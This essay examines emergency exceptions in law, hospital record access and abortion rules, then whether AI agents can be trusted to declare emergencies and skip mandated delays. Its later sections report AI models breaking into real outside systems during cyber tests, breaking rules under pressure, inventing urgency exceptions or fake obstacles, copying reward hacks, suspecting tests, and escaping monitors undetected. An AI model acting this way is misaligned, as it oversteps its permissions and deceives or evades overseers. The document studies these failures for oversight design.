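Life tenure gives American federal judges strong independence, and they can stop a policy or order refunds. But they usually lack a legal definition of an emergency to apply. Farrier (2026), in *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*, points out that the National Emergencies Act set up a process for declaring emergencies without defining one. IEEPA, the sanctions law, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but it leaves the president to identify the threat.

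A challenger to an emergency measure can argue that no emergency exists or that the emergency law does not allow the measure. Judges are much more willing to consider the second argument, because interpreting statutes is their ordinary work and both sides have the same text. Whether a foreign threat is extraordinary depends on intelligence that the government holds and on how much risk the country should accept. A judge who wrongly finds no emergency may block the response to a real danger, and voters cannot remove the judge.

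Courts have also regarded foreign affairs as a matter for the elected branches. The Miller Center quotes a Supreme Court ruling from June 2025 in which the justices declined to "cavalierly interfere" with those branches' judgments. This deference is easier to defend if Congress can end a bad emergency itself, but it rarely can when the president objects.

### The tariff ruling of 2026

In early 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs in response. Most imports from Canada and Mexico faced a 25 percent duty, and imports from all trading partners faced at least 10 percent. The total duty on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Several small businesses and 12 states sued.

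In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that no court could review the declaration of an emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that, on the government's reading, the president could impose tariffs of any size for any length of time just by declaring an emergency, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him.

On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. The majority replied that the law lists nine things the president may do, including blocking and prohibiting imports, and that duties are not among them. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. No previous president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century.

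Roberts and two other justices added that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress must speak clearly when it hands over a power of such economic importance, even in emergency laws. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

The Court's holding did not depend on whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were emergencies. By Farrier's account, a lower court, the Court of International Trade, had found that a decades-old trade deficit did not count as an emergency under the law. It also ruled that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" trafficking, which IEEPA requires them to do. A judge can apply that requirement without deciding how serious the threat is, because it concerns only the link between the threat and the response.

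Trump announced new tariffs on the day of the ruling, under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that caps them at 15 percent and 150 days. The emergency law at issue in the ruling had given him a power with no such limits. But the review was slow, and by then the government had collected the earlier duties for about a year. The customs agency estimated that it would have to refund roughly $166 billion. Refunds go to the importers who paid the duties, so shoppers who paid higher prices may never get any of the money.

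### Should courts review more strictly?

In Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko argues that the tariff case is part of a wider change. Courts deferred to presidents while emergency laws were used mostly against foreign targets, she writes, and became more skeptical once presidents used them on the domestic economy. She counts 16 emergency declarations in 15 years that addressed purely domestic or mixed concerns, 13 of them in the last five. American companies can afford to sue and can invoke constitutional rights that foreign targets of sanctions often lack. Courts also blocked emergency measures under President Biden, including a pandemic eviction ban and the cancellation of student debt.

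Chachko proposes a rule she calls authority-matching. When a president uses a broad emergency law in a new way on a subject that a narrower law normally governs, judges should presume that Congress did not mean the emergency law to override the narrower one. Tariffs have their own statutes, with caps and required investigations, so a court would presume that IEEPA does not cover them. She prefers this rule to the major questions doctrine because almost any response to a real emergency is economically important, and because Congress deliberately writes emergency laws in vague terms.

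Authority-matching would let judges stop many pretextual uses of emergency powers without deciding whether there is an emergency. It would do little about a president who falsely claims an emergency and then uses the law in the normal way. The arms-sale waiver, for example, is already the specific law on its subject, so authority-matching would not stop a needless waiver.

Farrier doubts that the Supreme Court will restrain the president consistently. By late December 2025 the Court had sided with the administration at least in part on 23 of 32 requests for urgent relief, and she cites research finding that the current justices are less likely to check a president of their own party. The administration chose which cases to bring, so it would probably win less often in other cases. The tariff ruling also counts against the partisan explanation, since three of the six justices in the majority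 were Republican appointees, including two appointed by Trump. In that case, though, the Court did not have to contradict the president's account of the facts.

Somin and Braver want judges to do that too. The usual objection, that a court would second-guess people who had to act fast with secret information, weakens as time passes. A judge who asks a year later whether a threat is still extraordinary has a full record and no need to hurry. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to find that President Yoon had no legal grounds for martial law. The objection is much stronger early in a crisis, because a judge who wrongly denies an emergency could cause great harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

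### Breaking the glass in hospital records

Courts deal with a few large emergencies. Hospitals have the opposite problem, with thousands of small ones that nobody has time to read about.

Hospital software normally opens a patient's record only to the staff treating that patient. Many systems include an override, known as "break the glass", for cases where a doctor unexpectedly needs a record and waiting for access could be dangerous, such as when an unconscious stranger arrives. According to the American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the user must give extra proof of identity and a specific reason before the record opens. The system also logs the access. Staff decide for themselves whether there is an emergency, and any restraint on misuse comes from the chance that someone will check the log.

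Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a Norwegian hospital system that made heavy use of such overrides. They found the uses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and the stated reasons were so uninformative. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for what appears to be the same research. About 45 percent of users had used overrides, opening the records of about half of 100,000 patients.

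Those figures greatly overstate how common emergencies were, because the hospitals had two kinds of override. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis (Hystad, 2014), reports one month of data from eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff used a general override, meant for legitimate needs that the access rules did not foresee, in 54,096 record openings, or 17 percent of the total. They used the emergency override only 67 times, or about once in every 4,700 openings.

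The emergency override may have been used little because real emergencies were rare. But it was also more trouble to use. Systems typically made users retype a password and give an explanation, and under Norwegian guidelines hospitals should now follow up every use as an irregularity. A separate general override for ordinary surprises kept emergency uses few enough to review, but the general override became routine. At one Oslo hospital, a third of its heaviest users did not deliberately choose among the listed reasons.

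Software can reduce a huge log to a number of cases that people can review. In a pilot project at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012, a program scored about 7.3 million record openings by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 especially high scores, and the hospital passed 29 of those cases to department heads. These counts do not show how many improper openings the program missed.

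Australia has a much smaller log for its national health record system and still reviews it poorly. Patients can restrict who sees their record, and staff may override the restriction only if they reasonably believe it necessary to lessen a serious threat. If the threat is to an individual, getting consent must also be unreasonable or impracticable. The override lasts five days, according to OAIC's *My Health Record emergency access function*. The national audit office, the ANAO, found in 2019 that monthly use had risen from 80 to 205 in eight months. The patient had set a restriction to override in only 8.2 percent of cases. The agency running the system asked for an explanation each time. Some organizations never replied, and some replies suggested a breach of the law, but the agency had not reported any of them to the privacy regulator.

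That regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, later surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies whose logs showed emergency access in 2022. *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024) reports that 65 percent of those who answered the question said no such access had taken place. Fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs. More than 63 percent gave no reason that met the legal test for an emergency, although this figure seems to include the 31 percent who said they did not use the function.

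Much of this misuse was probably harmless. The most common reason outside the legal test was patient consent, which is a lawful reason but not an emergency. Only 5 percent gave no lawful reason. But these answers are uncertain because the organizations knew too little about their own use of the exception. Of the 16 that had noticed possible misuse, five said they had told the regulator, which could confirm only three of those reports.

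Australia has a definition, a record and an independent regulator, but it lacks a consequence. Even a mild one can work if it comes promptly. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees of a large American medical center who had opened records without permission. The center emailed 219 of them that night to say that the system had detected the access. During the seven-month study, 2 percent of this group did it again, compared with 40 percent of those who received no email.

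The trial covered snooping in general, not false emergencies, and Culbertson works for a company that sells software to monitor such access. Still, the gap is very large, and the center disciplined nobody until the trial was over. The email itself carried no penalty, but it changed the employees' estimate of the chance of being caught, and they presumably feared later punishment.

Surveillance can also deter people from doing their jobs. Hystad cites a Norwegian survey in which 5.1 percent of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another survey, 14.7 percent agreed at least slightly that logging had stopped them from reading something they needed for work.

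### Medical emergencies in abortion law

The penalties for opening a record are light, but under abortion law in some American states, the person who certifies the emergency risks prison.

Many states require a wait, often 24 hours, between counseling and an abortion, except in medical emergencies. The Pennsylvania law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) relied on the doctor's "good faith clinical judgment" that the abortion was immediately necessary to prevent death, or that delay would risk serious and irreversible harm. After the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, about a dozen states banned abortion at nearly every stage, so the emergency exception now determines whether a woman can have an abortion in those states at all.

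A good-faith standard protects a doctor who honestly believed there was an emergency, even if other doctors disagree. An objective standard also requires the belief to be one that a reasonable doctor could hold. Texas uses an objective standard, "reasonable medical judgment". In December 2023 its Supreme Court ruled against Kate Cox, who sought an abortion for a pregnancy with a usually fatal fetal condition, partly because her doctor had sworn only to a good-faith belief that she qualified for the exception.

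Supporters of the objective standard argue that without it, a doctor who thinks every pregnancy is dangerous could exempt every patient, and that malpractice law already holds doctors to what is reasonable. For people who believe that a fetus has the same right to life as anyone else, a false emergency is also a wrongful death, so H is enormous.

Critics answer that malpractice usually ends in an insurance payment, while a Texas doctor risks up to life in prison, a civil penalty of at least $100,000 and the loss of a license. A jury would choose between rival experts long after the doctor had to decide. Many critics also think a woman should be free to end a pregnancy without an emergency, in which case H is small or zero, and no choice of reviewer or standard can settle that disagreement.

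The two standards also differ in how often they expose a doctor to punishment for acting in a real emergency, a risk the earlier formula assumed was zero. Suppose the sanction is 5,000 and a court wrongly rejects a true emergency 2 percent of the time. A doctor who is certain of the emergency then faces an expected penalty of 100 for acting, and is better off waiting if the harm to the patient would feel like a loss of less than 100. A good-faith standard lowers the expected penalty by making wrongful convictions less likely, and a smaller sanction lowers it directly.

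There is evidence that doctors do wait. Nambiar and colleagues (2022) studied 28 patients at two Dallas hospitals who had serious complications at 22 weeks of pregnancy or earlier, after Texas banned most abortions from about six weeks in September 2021. Doctors watched them for an average of nine days before judging their lives to be in immediate danger. Fifty-seven percent suffered a serious complication, compared with 33 percent of similar patients in other states who chose to end the pregnancy at once. The study is small, and its comparison group came from separate research. In 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that the rate of sepsis among women hospitalized in Texas while losing a pregnancy in the second trimester had risen by more than 50 percent after the ban. ProPublica's data cover many more patients but cannot show why any one of them became ill.

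Defenders of the bans say the laws already allowed treatment in such cases, and blame hospitals and lawyers for reading them too cautiously. Critics reply that anyone facing those penalties would be cautious. Both could be right about the same case, since a law can allow treatment while its penalties discourage it.

Changing the standard alone may not solve the problem. The 2021 Texas law exempted cases where the doctor "believes" there is an emergency, and the delays happened anyway. Idaho's ban also uses a good-faith standard, but it allowed abortions only to prevent death, not serious injury. While the ban was fully enforceable in early 2024, the state's largest hospital system airlifted six pregnant patients to other states in about four months, compared with one in all of 2023.

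Texas has since kept its objective standard but made it safer for doctors. In May 2024 its Supreme Court held that the danger need not be imminent, and that prosecutors must prove that no reasonable doctor would have considered the abortion necessary. Legislators wrote much of this into law in 2025. An honest doctor whose judgment some colleagues would share should now be safe from conviction, but could still face the expense and fear of an investigation.

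### Breaking the rule openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross proposes dealing with the gravest emergencies without an exception in the law. Under his model, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe should commit it, admit it publicly and ask the people to excuse it. They can do so through a law that shields the official, a pardon or a jury's refusal to convict. If they refuse, the official may face prosecution, lawsuits or impeachment.

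Gross's main reason is that emergency powers written into law tend to stay there and spread to ordinary cases, as the American sanctions emergencies did. An act that everyone agrees was illegal sets no legal precedent, even if the public forgives it. He also expects officials to be careful because they cannot know beforehand whether the public will forgive them.

In 1807, after a British warship attacked the USS Chesapeake, Thomas Jefferson bought military supplies without first getting the required approval from Congress. He then told Congress what he had done and asked it to approve the spending, which it did.

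Critics reply that this invites abuse. A frightened public may excuse almost anything, especially if the victims are foreigners or an unpopular minority with few votes. Officials who expect this face little risk, so the uncertainty that is supposed to restrain them disappears. Later officials also learn from each pardon what the public will tolerate, so it can work as a precedent even if no court treats it as one. Gross can answer that fear sways legislatures and judges too, and that under his model officials at least have to say which rule they broke.

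That confession may be the hardest part to obtain, because an official who can find a lawyer to call the act legal has no reason to admit a crime. When the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring became public in 2005, the Bush administration defended it as lawful. Gross's model would have required the president to announce the program himself and admit that it broke the law, and the announcement might have warned the people the program was meant to catch.

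The model also works only where someone can break the rule, so it does not help with a timelock that has no bypass, such as Compound's in 2021.

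## How well AI systems judge their own emergencies

People have misused emergency exceptions for centuries, so drafters know roughly what to guard against. They know much less about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software on their own. A company can delay some of an agent's actions, such as a large payment or a change to a live system, to give a person time to object. If the agent could end the delay by declaring an emergency, the safeguard would depend on how well the agent judges its situation and whether it follows a rule that blocks its task. Most of the evidence on both comes from simulations, including a few that turned out to be connected to the real world.

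### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, the model was given a fictional scenario and told to retrieve a secret from a target machine. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The safeguards that restrict hacking in Anthropic's released products were off, as is usual in such tests.

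Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a replica of the whole internet. It eventually recognized its mistake and stopped at once, but when researchers re-ran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and couldn't.

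Anthropic first attributed three of these incidents mainly to operational failures, since the models kept writing that everything was simulated, but changed its view after further experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the task history, and the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. When the researchers edited the original transcript to make the real surroundings more obvious, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

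Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly when nothing depended on the answer. Anthropic calls the first fault biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing. It calls the second recklessness.

The prompts in these cases had given the models false information and told them to hack something. None of the cases was an emergency, and no model was deciding whether to skip a wait. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, and it considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But an agent that declares an emergency has to make a similar judgement, because the evidence will often be mixed and one reading lets the agent continue its task.

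### When the estimate itself is biased

In the earlier model of penalties, the actor knows the probability of a real emergency, p, but is tempted to ignore it. A penalty (K) of 1,000 then makes the actor skip the delay only when p exceeds 0.9. But an agent whose goal has biased its judgment might sincerely put p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.5, and it would skip the delay despite the penalty. With the same harms as before, skipping causes an average of 450 units of damage, compared with 50 for waiting.

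A penalty high enough to deter this claim would also deter an agent that was right to be 95 percent sure. Penalties work best on an agent that knows it is exaggerating.

Bias also makes the record unreliable for a later reviewer. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. A model that convinces itself that there is an emergency leaves pages of reasoning that support its claim, whereas an official who lies about one may leave an email that contradicts the lie.

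### Rules under deadlines and targets

Other experiments test whether models break a rule they understand. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested 12 models in 5,874 simulated work scenarios involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or gathering resources without permission). Each scenario had two tools meant to finish the task. The instructions forbade one and described the damage it would do. The other always returned an error that the model could not fix.

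The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages on one theme, such as a deadline, a financial loss or a lack of oversight. A model failed the scenario if it used the forbidden tool even once.

| Model | Failed with no pressure | Failed under full pressure | Same, with a harmless name for the forbidden tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
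| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the researchers asked directly whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Failures rose when the researchers gave the tool a harmless name, even though they kept the warning in place.

The test is harsher than a mandated delay, because a delayed actor can finish its task by waiting, while these models could finish only by breaking the rule. The runs under pressure also lasted up to 156 turns, compared with 12 without it, so some of the increase may come from more chances to fail. Extra chances can't explain all of it, since more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier.

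In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied something closer to self-certification. They set up 12 models from 11 developers as a company's purchasing assistant and asked each to choose a supplier for toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others and took seven or eight days to deliver instead of two or three.

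In one version, the prompt mentioned the regulation in neutral terms and described enforcement as weak. When the employee added that the toner order was urgent, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9 percent of the time, and ten of them never did. The regulation had no exception for urgent orders, so the models in effect invented one. The researchers then added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked. Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance, but no other model complied more than 45 percent of the time.

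Several of these models mostly ignored the neutrally worded rule even without a deadline. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, complied only 8 percent of the time. The result is more worrying for Qwen, which complied at least 84 percent of the time without a deadline but fell to zero with one. Most of the 12 were open-weight models, which companies can run and modify themselves. Compliance was similar whether the models were buying more or less critical items, but the main experiments all involved choosing a supplier under one environmental rule.

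Models also responded to penalties, though not exactly as the earlier formula predicts. When the prompt firmly required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. Adding a small fine and an unlikely audit cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 percent to 34 percent, and a large fine with a likely audit brought it back to 100. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which more parents came late after daycare centers began fining lateness, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A weak penalty for falsely claiming an emergency could therefore lead to more false claims than no penalty would.

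Pressure can come from the task itself. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found that agents planning trips broke more of their constraints when the task ran past 50 steps or the tools became unreliable, although nobody had urged them on. They also report that stronger reasoning sped up this decline, because the models used it to build justifications. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents over 30 simulated business periods. As their targets rose, some agents began to break constraints they had previously respected, while others never did.

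Agents can also get around a limit even when each one follows its own rules. In a simulation described in *EAIR* (2026), each customer-service agent could approve payments of up to $20, and together the agents had a cap of $40 a quarter. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, 47 of them through several payments that were each allowed. The State Department's arms transfers below the notice threshold had a similar effect.

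### Would a model make up an emergency?

No published study seems to have tested whether a model will declare an emergency it knows to be false in order to escape a wait. The closest evidence concerns made-up obstacles. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes agents with conflicting instructions, such as to satisfy a customer without revealing certain information. When these agents got stuck, they sometimes invented an audit, a software timeout or a company policy and presented it to the user as fact. The researchers used another model to probe the agents, but they argue that ordinary restrictions and routine software failures can create the same conflicts without anyone trying to trick an agent. These agents were excusing a failure to act, whereas a false emergency would excuse acting too soon, but in both cases the agent invents a fact about operations that the listener can't easily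 check.

Okamoto and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader under pressure to perform, made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasoning from its manager. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Most of the rule-breaking in these experiments was open, however. Of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, 96 percent came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation, so a reviewer could find them by reading the log. The other 4 percent would look like ordinary purchases, and some of the most compliant models had the highest shares of these silent violations.

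### Several AI approvers may amount to one

A company could require other AI models to confirm an agent's emergency. They would answer in seconds, so the check would add almost no delay. Its benefit depends on whether the approvers make different mistakes, because if the same deception reaches all of them, having more approvers adds almost no protection.

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so they tend to have the same blind spots. Using models from different companies may help less than it seems, because developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. In the toner experiment, the same plea of urgency worked on models from 11 developers. A council of one model from each developer would have approved the purchase almost every time.

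Approvers can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade cheating by writing code to fit the test. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work from their teammates.

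The 94 percent figure is for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. After the models saw one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only one kind of task.

Objections were much less effective after a cheat had been accepted. When the shared record contained no verdict on the cheat, a warning from an honest agent limited cheating to 20 percent. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning. Approvers who can see earlier votes may likewise give too much weight to the first "yes", so each should decide before seeing the others' answers.

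But Vaid was studying agents that did the work. In his one test of approval, a reviewer running on GPT-5.6 Luna approved only one of 172 cheats, though the same model had readily copied cheats itself. A model may therefore be stricter when it reviews an act than when it does the task itself. The reviewer's job was fairly easy, though, because all the evidence was in the code. A claim that a server is under attack depends on facts outside the request, and an approver may know only what the requesting agent has told it.

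Anthropic ran into this problem when it checked which of its monitors would have caught the break-ins. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The monitors that block actions while a model is working reliably caught such behavior.

The fresh copies of Mythos 5 had the same weights as the original but read the evidence better because they had not spent hours on the task, which suggests a partial remedy. An approver that sees the raw evidence without the agent's goal or argument may be more independent than another company's model that reads the agent's summary. The approver would still miss whatever the evidence left out, and outsiders can forge evidence to create false urgency.

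### Why rehearsals may mislead

Researchers can measure an agent's judgement by staging emergencies, some real and some false, and counting its mistakes. This works badly if the agent suspects that an emergency is staged.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result. But *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the institute also found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether someone is monitoring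 them.

An earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The two figures come from different tests and do not establish a trend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this suspicion peaked in certain scenarios, including those that gave the model a lot of autonomy. A staged emergency in which the model may act alone is one such scenario.

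Suppose an agent declares a false emergency 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of rehearsals but only 5 percent of real cases, its error rate will be about 1.8 percent in rehearsals and about 19 percent in real cases. Testers could look only at the rehearsals in which the agent suspected nothing, but there would be just 40 of them in every 1,000. Even if the agent made no mistakes in those 40, its true error rate could be as high as 7 percent.

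Rehearsed emergencies would be representative if the agent suspected a test just as often in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often models raise the possibility of a test and how well they can tell tests from real use. But an agent that can't tell them apart is also dangerous, because it may treat a real emergency as an exercise or do real damage believing that nothing is at stake. Mythos 5 gave that belief as its justification for a break-in.

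### The case for letting the model decide

Speed is the strongest argument for trusting an agent with the exception. An agent that notices an attack can respond in seconds, while many thefts finish before a blockchain council can act. An agent can also monitor around the clock, whereas nobody noticed the Ronin Bridge theft for days.

Newer models also behave better in some tests. Anthropic ran several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer two did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real system might be lower. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had become less common over successive models and that additional alignment training reduced it.

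People also have a poor record of judging their own emergencies, as New York's tattoo fund and the 2019 arms sales show. Neither Okamoto and colleagues nor Vaid gave people the same tasks, so their results don't show that a purchasing clerk with a deadline would have done better.

Even a fraction of a 30 percent rate of serious misconduct would be far too high for an actor that decides alone. Tests before release may also miss the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and better than other developers' models, but noted that it sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company later acknowledged that those tests had not led it to expect misconduct as severe as the break-in.

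As models' conduct has improved, they have also become better at escaping notice. In a UK AISI experiment that 凤凰网 describes, researchers told models to try to leave a weakly protected test environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. As detection gets harder, a model that falsely claims an emergency faces a smaller expected penalty.

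Models are also leaving less of a record of their reasoning. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A reviewer who wants to know why an agent declared an emergency may find no written reasoning.

An AI agent that monitors events constantly will raise more false alarms than a person with the same error rate, because it checks more events. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 events a day, one of which is a real emergency that it always recognizes, and it mistakes 1 percent of the others for emergencies. It will declare about 11 emergencies a day, ten of them false. Each claim then has about a 9 percent chance of being real, which is too low to justify skipping the delay even where waiting through a real emergency does nine times as much harm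 as acting on a false one. A person who checks ten events a day with the same error rate raises a false alarm about once in ten days.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents lean strongly against self-certification.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command that ranks the company's instructions first, then developers', then users'. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, as a model would if it broke a rule to avert a disaster. The October 29 revision added a principle on cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A mandated delay gives people time to do this, so an agent that cut the delay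 short on its own judgement would be working against the principle.

The revision also gives models more room for judgement. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This leaves open what an agent should do when a rule requires it to wait, nobody has mentioned emergencies, and it has good reason to think its principals would want it to act. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in substance to the old one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples in the spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

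Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on explanation and judgement but takes a similar position. Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, and should avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Claude may object or refuse to continue, and should prefer those responses to drastic action on its own initiative. It should also be skeptical when someone appeals to urgency or special authority.

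The constitution's reasons for this caution closely match the later evidence. Claude often lacks context and cannot verify what it sees. Someone may be deceiving it, and a plausible chain of reasoning can lead it to a harmful conclusion. Copies of a model have the same weights, so their mistakes are correlated. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about five months after publishing these warnings, so writing a rule down, even with good reasons, does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

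Anthropic accepts that, under the policy, a model that never acts against human oversight will hold back in some cases where acting would have been right. The company hopes these cases are rare and considers them acceptable while nobody can reliably check a model's judgement.

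## Choosing a design for delays on AI actions

As long as nobody can reliably check a model's judgement, a company that delays an agent's actions has to decide in advance which actions may skip the delay and who may authorize that. Governments and engineers have already written some rules of this kind, including a US military rule for autonomous weapons.

### The waiver for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. They check, for example, that the weapon will stop or ask its operator if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. The review has no fixed length, but it works much like a mandated delay because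 the weapon cannot proceed until the review ends.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these approvals "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any one of four named officials. The paragraph on waivers does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. A waiver removes the senior officials' check, but the directive's separate testing requirements still apply.

The program seeking the weapon can't request a waiver, so the trigger is independent, but only weakly. The four officials who may request one are the same four who share the two reviews. An official who requests a waiver gives up their own say in the reviews, but also bypasses the other reviewers, who may have had doubts. Everyone involved also works for the department that wants the weapon.

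The public knows little about how often the department uses the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no program had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

Congress has since closed part of this gap. Under AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Congress also receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research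 Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These rules create a record, but Congress may not learn of a waiver until a month after it takes effect, and its consent isn't required.

A different part of the directive is a better model for AI agents. Some weapons never need the senior review, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast for normal procedures. These defensive weapons are exempt only if an operator supervises them and can stop them, and if they select only equipment as targets, not people. The drafters decided in calm conditions which fast actions were acceptable, so nobody has to declare an emergency during an attack.

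The rules described above are from the January 2023 text. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that on June 5, 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Secretary of Defense how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are the hardest evidence to collect on emergency decisions because they usually go uninvestigated.

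### Controls for software agents

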